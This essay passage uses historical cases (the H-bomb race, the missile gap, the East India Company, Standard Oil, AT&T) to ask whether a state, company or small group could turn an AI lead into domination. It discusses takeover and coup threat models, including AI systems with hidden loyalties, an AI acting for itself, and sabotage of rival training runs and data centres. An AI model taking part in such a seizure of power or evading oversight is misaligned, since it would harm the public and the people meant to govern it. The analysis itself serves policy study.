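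*Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, finds that project a closer match for AI than the Manhattan Project. Physicists already had a working weapon and were trying to make it far more powerful. Secrets were leaking to a communist rival, and a shortage of computing power slowed the work. Fuchs had left Los Alamos before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that worked in 1951, and most historians think Soviet physicists reached a similar design on their own in 1954. This is a good example of a follower rediscovering an important secret within a few years.

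People rarely separate the claims behind an AI Manhattan Project. Mateusz lists four: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that the United States would benefit from having one, that it could get one soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing would still be its best choice after rivals had responded. Someone could accept the first two and reject the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing undermine the case for it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that going faster clearly serves the self-interest of the country or company that does it.

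Their arguments are about whether to race, not whether the winner could dominate. The danger of a pre-emptive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe is greatest if the winner could dominate.

### Races against rivals who had stopped or never started

States have sometimes raced hard against programmes that barely existed. *Are you really in a race?* describes two American cases.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Roosevelt to support atomic research because Germany might build a bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, so the fear was reasonable. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not know this and kept going. In its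 peak year, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American economic output.

In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap". The air force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. With that many missiles it could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and then made demands. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. The military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the American response, later described the fear as an illusion.

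Between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence also wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had 30 bombers of the type that worried the Americans, and it only ever built 93. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the United States was secretly continuing a biological weapons programme that President Nixon had closed, and built the largest such programme in history.

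The essay selects cases in which states overestimated a rival, so it can't show how common such overestimates are. It mentions errors in the other direction, including American overconfidence about the Soviet bomb. Its estimate that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade is speculative. But the cases show that governments with large intelligence services can be badly wrong about who is ahead.

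Such errors can affect how a leader uses a lead. A commenter on Kokotajlo's argument pointed out that leaders need only believe they have a decisive advantage to start a war. Overestimating rivals could instead prevent a takeover by deterring a state from using an advantage it has. Even after the 1961 estimate corrected the numbers, American superiority did not bring control over the Soviet Union, which put missiles in Cuba the following year. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

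The two sides are not in the same position with AI today, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models, which anyone can test. But the two sides could still easily misjudge each other's intentions. Mateusz thinks China wants to lead in AI and use it to become richer and stronger, but he finds no clear evidence that it is racing for world domination. He worries that an American crash programme could persuade it to start.

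### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the best example of a company that came to rule a country. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with a few fortified ports.

That changed in Bengal, one of the richest parts of India. The company had instructed Robert Clive to trade and stay out of local politics, but he conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of Bengal's ruler. On 23 June 1757 Clive led about 3,000 men against some 50,000 at Plassey. Mir Jafar kept much of that army out of the fight, and the company made him ruler afterwards. The company received about £2.5 million and Clive received £234,000. Much like the conquistadors, Clive won with a small force by turning local leaders against each other, but he did it without an epidemic that had just destroyed the other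 side.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory, which brought in more taxes. By the early nineteenth century the company had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and controlled much of the subcontinent. This was a powerful cumulative advantage in Hanson's terms, and it also met Yudkowsky's condition that each gain help to produce the next.

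The company was much less powerful in Britain. By 1772 it was close to bankruptcy and needed a government loan. Parliament lent it the money and, in 1773, passed a law that gave ministers some oversight of its rule in India. It then took the company's powers away in stages:

| Date | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1784 | Put the company's political decisions under a board of ministers |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India |
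| 1833 | Stopped it from trading altogether |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown, after a large rebellion the year before |

The company therefore ruled in India for about a century after Plassey, but it never came close to ruling Britain. It depended on Parliament to renew its charter and on the Royal Navy to protect its ships. Its army was months away by sea, and its directors lived where the government could arrest them. It could delay reform, however. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and in 1783 it helped King George III defeat a bill that would have put it under much tighter control than the law that followed in 1784.

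### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil dominated the American oil industry for decades without acquiring any territory or army. John D. Rockefeller founded the company in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled some 90 per cent of American oil refining. It got secret discounts from railways, bought competitors and undercut those that refused to sell. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 parts. By then, new oilfields and competitors had already reduced its share to less than two-thirds. Rockefeller became even richer after the split because the shares of the separate companies rose.

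AT&T's dominance lasted even longer. Its parent, the Bell company, began with Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent of 1876. After the main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had about half of American telephones. AT&T recovered by buying many of them and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913 it avoided an antitrust case by agreeing to connect independent companies, and for most of the century it was a government-regulated monopoly.

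The US government also forced AT&T to share its technology. In a 1956 settlement, AT&T agreed to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free and to stay out of most businesses other than telephones. The patents covered work from Bell Labs, where AT&T's researchers had invented the transistor. A government can thus stop a company from keeping its discoveries to itself by ordering it to license them. The government sued again in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies.

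Both companies used their money, lawyers and political allies to delay the government for years, but neither could refuse a final court order. Microsoft avoided a break-up only because it won that part of its case on appeal.

### Force, distance and speed

The East India Company became a ruler because it had soldiers and Britain was too far away to supervise them. A letter from London took about half a year to reach Bengal, so Clive could win a battle before his employers knew he had fought one. Standard Oil and AT&T had no army, and American police could reach all their refineries and telephone exchanges.

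By this comparison, today's AI companies are much more like AT&T. Their data centres are large, fixed and dependent on power lines, and their executives live in countries with functioning courts. But AI companies may have two advantages that AT&T lacked. A system that can break into computers is a kind of force, and a company could develop one without visible preparation. Governments may also know less about a company's unreleased models than they did about the number of AT&T's telephones, which would make the company harder to oversee, as distance did for the East India Company.

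It is harder to judge whether governments would act quickly enough. Parliament took 16 years after Plassey to pass its first law on the East India Company's rule. Standard Oil had dominated refining for about 30 years when the Supreme Court broke it up, and the last AT&T case took a decade. An AI company that needed only two years to become too powerful to control would reach that point well before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

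But governments can act much faster in an emergency. In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress authorised President Wilson to take over the telephone network. He had control of it about two weeks later and returned it the following year. The ordinary pace of antitrust law is therefore a poor guide to how fast a government would act if it thought a company was about to challenge its authority. It would first have to recognise the danger, though, and have the legal power to act. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months.

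*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of progress from 1925 takes ten years. The United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. On the same scale, the American atomic monopoly would last about five months. If factories sped up too, the United States would still have 170 bombs by the end of the monopoly, but Truman would have had a tenth of the time to decide what to do with them. People and legislatures cannot make decisions ten times as fast, so faster technology favours whichever side needs fewer human decisions, most of all an AI acting for itself.

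### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Even a leader with its own government's support would have to deal with other states. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect those states to interfere long before the leader could dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

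The argument is that a rival has reason to stop the leading state's AI project whether or not the leader can control its AI. If the leader loses control, the rival may not survive. If the leader keeps control, it may be able to do whatever it likes to the rival. The rival can spy on the project, bribe employees to tamper with the training data or quietly degrade the training process. If that fails, it can launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power stations. As a last resort, it can threaten missile strikes on data centres or retaliation elsewhere. A leader that expects all this should not try for a monopoly.

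Hendrycks and colleagues think a leader could not easily protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and spies or hackers could still get in. They expect an American AI Manhattan Project to be visible from space and to depend on many researchers who are Chinese citizens.

States have sabotaged projects they considered dangerous. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos working with the British destroyed the heavy water stock at a Norwegian plant that supplied German nuclear research. But Germany had decided against building a bomb eight months earlier, so even a well-executed operation can target a threat that doesn't exist. In about 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges,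 but it only delayed Iran's nuclear program.

States have also held back from trying to stop a rival's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and used them to copy the bomb instead of trying to stop the project.

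Mateusz doubts that AI will make sabotage easy. Stuxnet took years to prepare, mostly because its makers needed detailed knowledge of one factory and a way into it. A superpower would guard its main AI project much better than Iran guarded its centrifuges. He uses this to question whether the United States could hold China back, but the argument applies equally to China holding back the United States.

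The theory's greatest weakness is timing. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can see an attack coming or is sure to survive it with enough weapons to respond. A rival that wants to stop an AI project must strike after the project becomes dangerous enough to justify the risk, but before it succeeds. Outsiders often learn about a new model months after the company has it. A rival might strike much too early, as the missile gap suggests, or notice too late, as the Soviet bomb test suggests. Sabotage is therefore a plausible check on a large, conspicuous national project that takes years, but it would be much less reliable against a sudden advance inside an ordinary company.

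A leader might also gain an advantage too gradually to provoke an attack. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a model of two competing blocs in which one can pull decisively ahead by using AI more widely and building more infrastructure, even if both have similar AI models. The model leaves out alliances and other countries, which have been among the main restraints on strong powers. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as a contrasting example. Thomas Edison led in electricity and got rich, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country soon had electricity. This is a good guide if AI is about as important as electricity, which people who expect a decisive advantage deny.

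### States, companies and small groups

Christiano conceded that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not extend this to companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the lead needed for domination depends on size. His figure of 30 years was based on great powers, so it would be too low for smaller actors. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have taken over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970.

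Countries can also combine AI with assets that companies lack, such as nuclear arsenals. One of Kokotajlo's readers imagined an AI that is good only at nuclear strategy and raises its owner's skill by the equivalent of 1,000 chess rating points, enough to win more than 99 per cent of the time. Many companies could build such a system, but only a state with a large nuclear arsenal could use it. The reader doubted that even such a state would risk a first strike.

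Kokotajlo still thought a corporation could gain a decisive advantage, and that it might do so by capturing its government instead of fighting it. The East India Company's friends in Parliament are a modest precedent, since they protected its privileges for decades but could not make Britain obey it. AI might give a company stronger methods. Officials who rely on a company's systems for intelligence, cyber defence and advice could struggle to act against it, or even to discover that they should. The company might then rule through the old government, as the conquistadors did.

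A government with several years of warning would probably act. It could take control of the leading company's most important decisions without formally owning the company, for example through security rules and contracts. It could also take the company's assets, as Christiano expected. But closer ties between the government and the company would also give whoever controls that government more access to the technology.

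*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people might use AI to seize power in their own country. Coups have always needed cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev's government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. If soldiers and civil servants did their work through AI, or were replaced by it, they could no longer block a coup by refusing to take part. Davidson and colleagues worry most about AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders, systems whose loyalties their builders have hidden, and a small group's exclusive access to the best models.

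Seizing power within one country needs a much smaller lead than conquering the world. The group would have to defeat only its own country's institutions, not foreign armies, and it might already hold high office. If that country also led the world in AI, the group would inherit the country's advantage over other states. But nobody has yet put AI in charge of enough soldiers, police or officials to make their consent unnecessary, and governments can decide not to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main dangers. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies and keeping the best models available to many users.

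Some government actions in 2026 affect how a lead might turn into power. Joint tests, such as the British and American tests of Kimi K3, reduce the chance of another missile gap because governments learn from them what a released model can do. The American effort to stop distillation helps the leader and could leave fewer rivals able to restrain it. To stop a company or a small group from using a model in secret, though, officials would also need to know what the model can do before its release.
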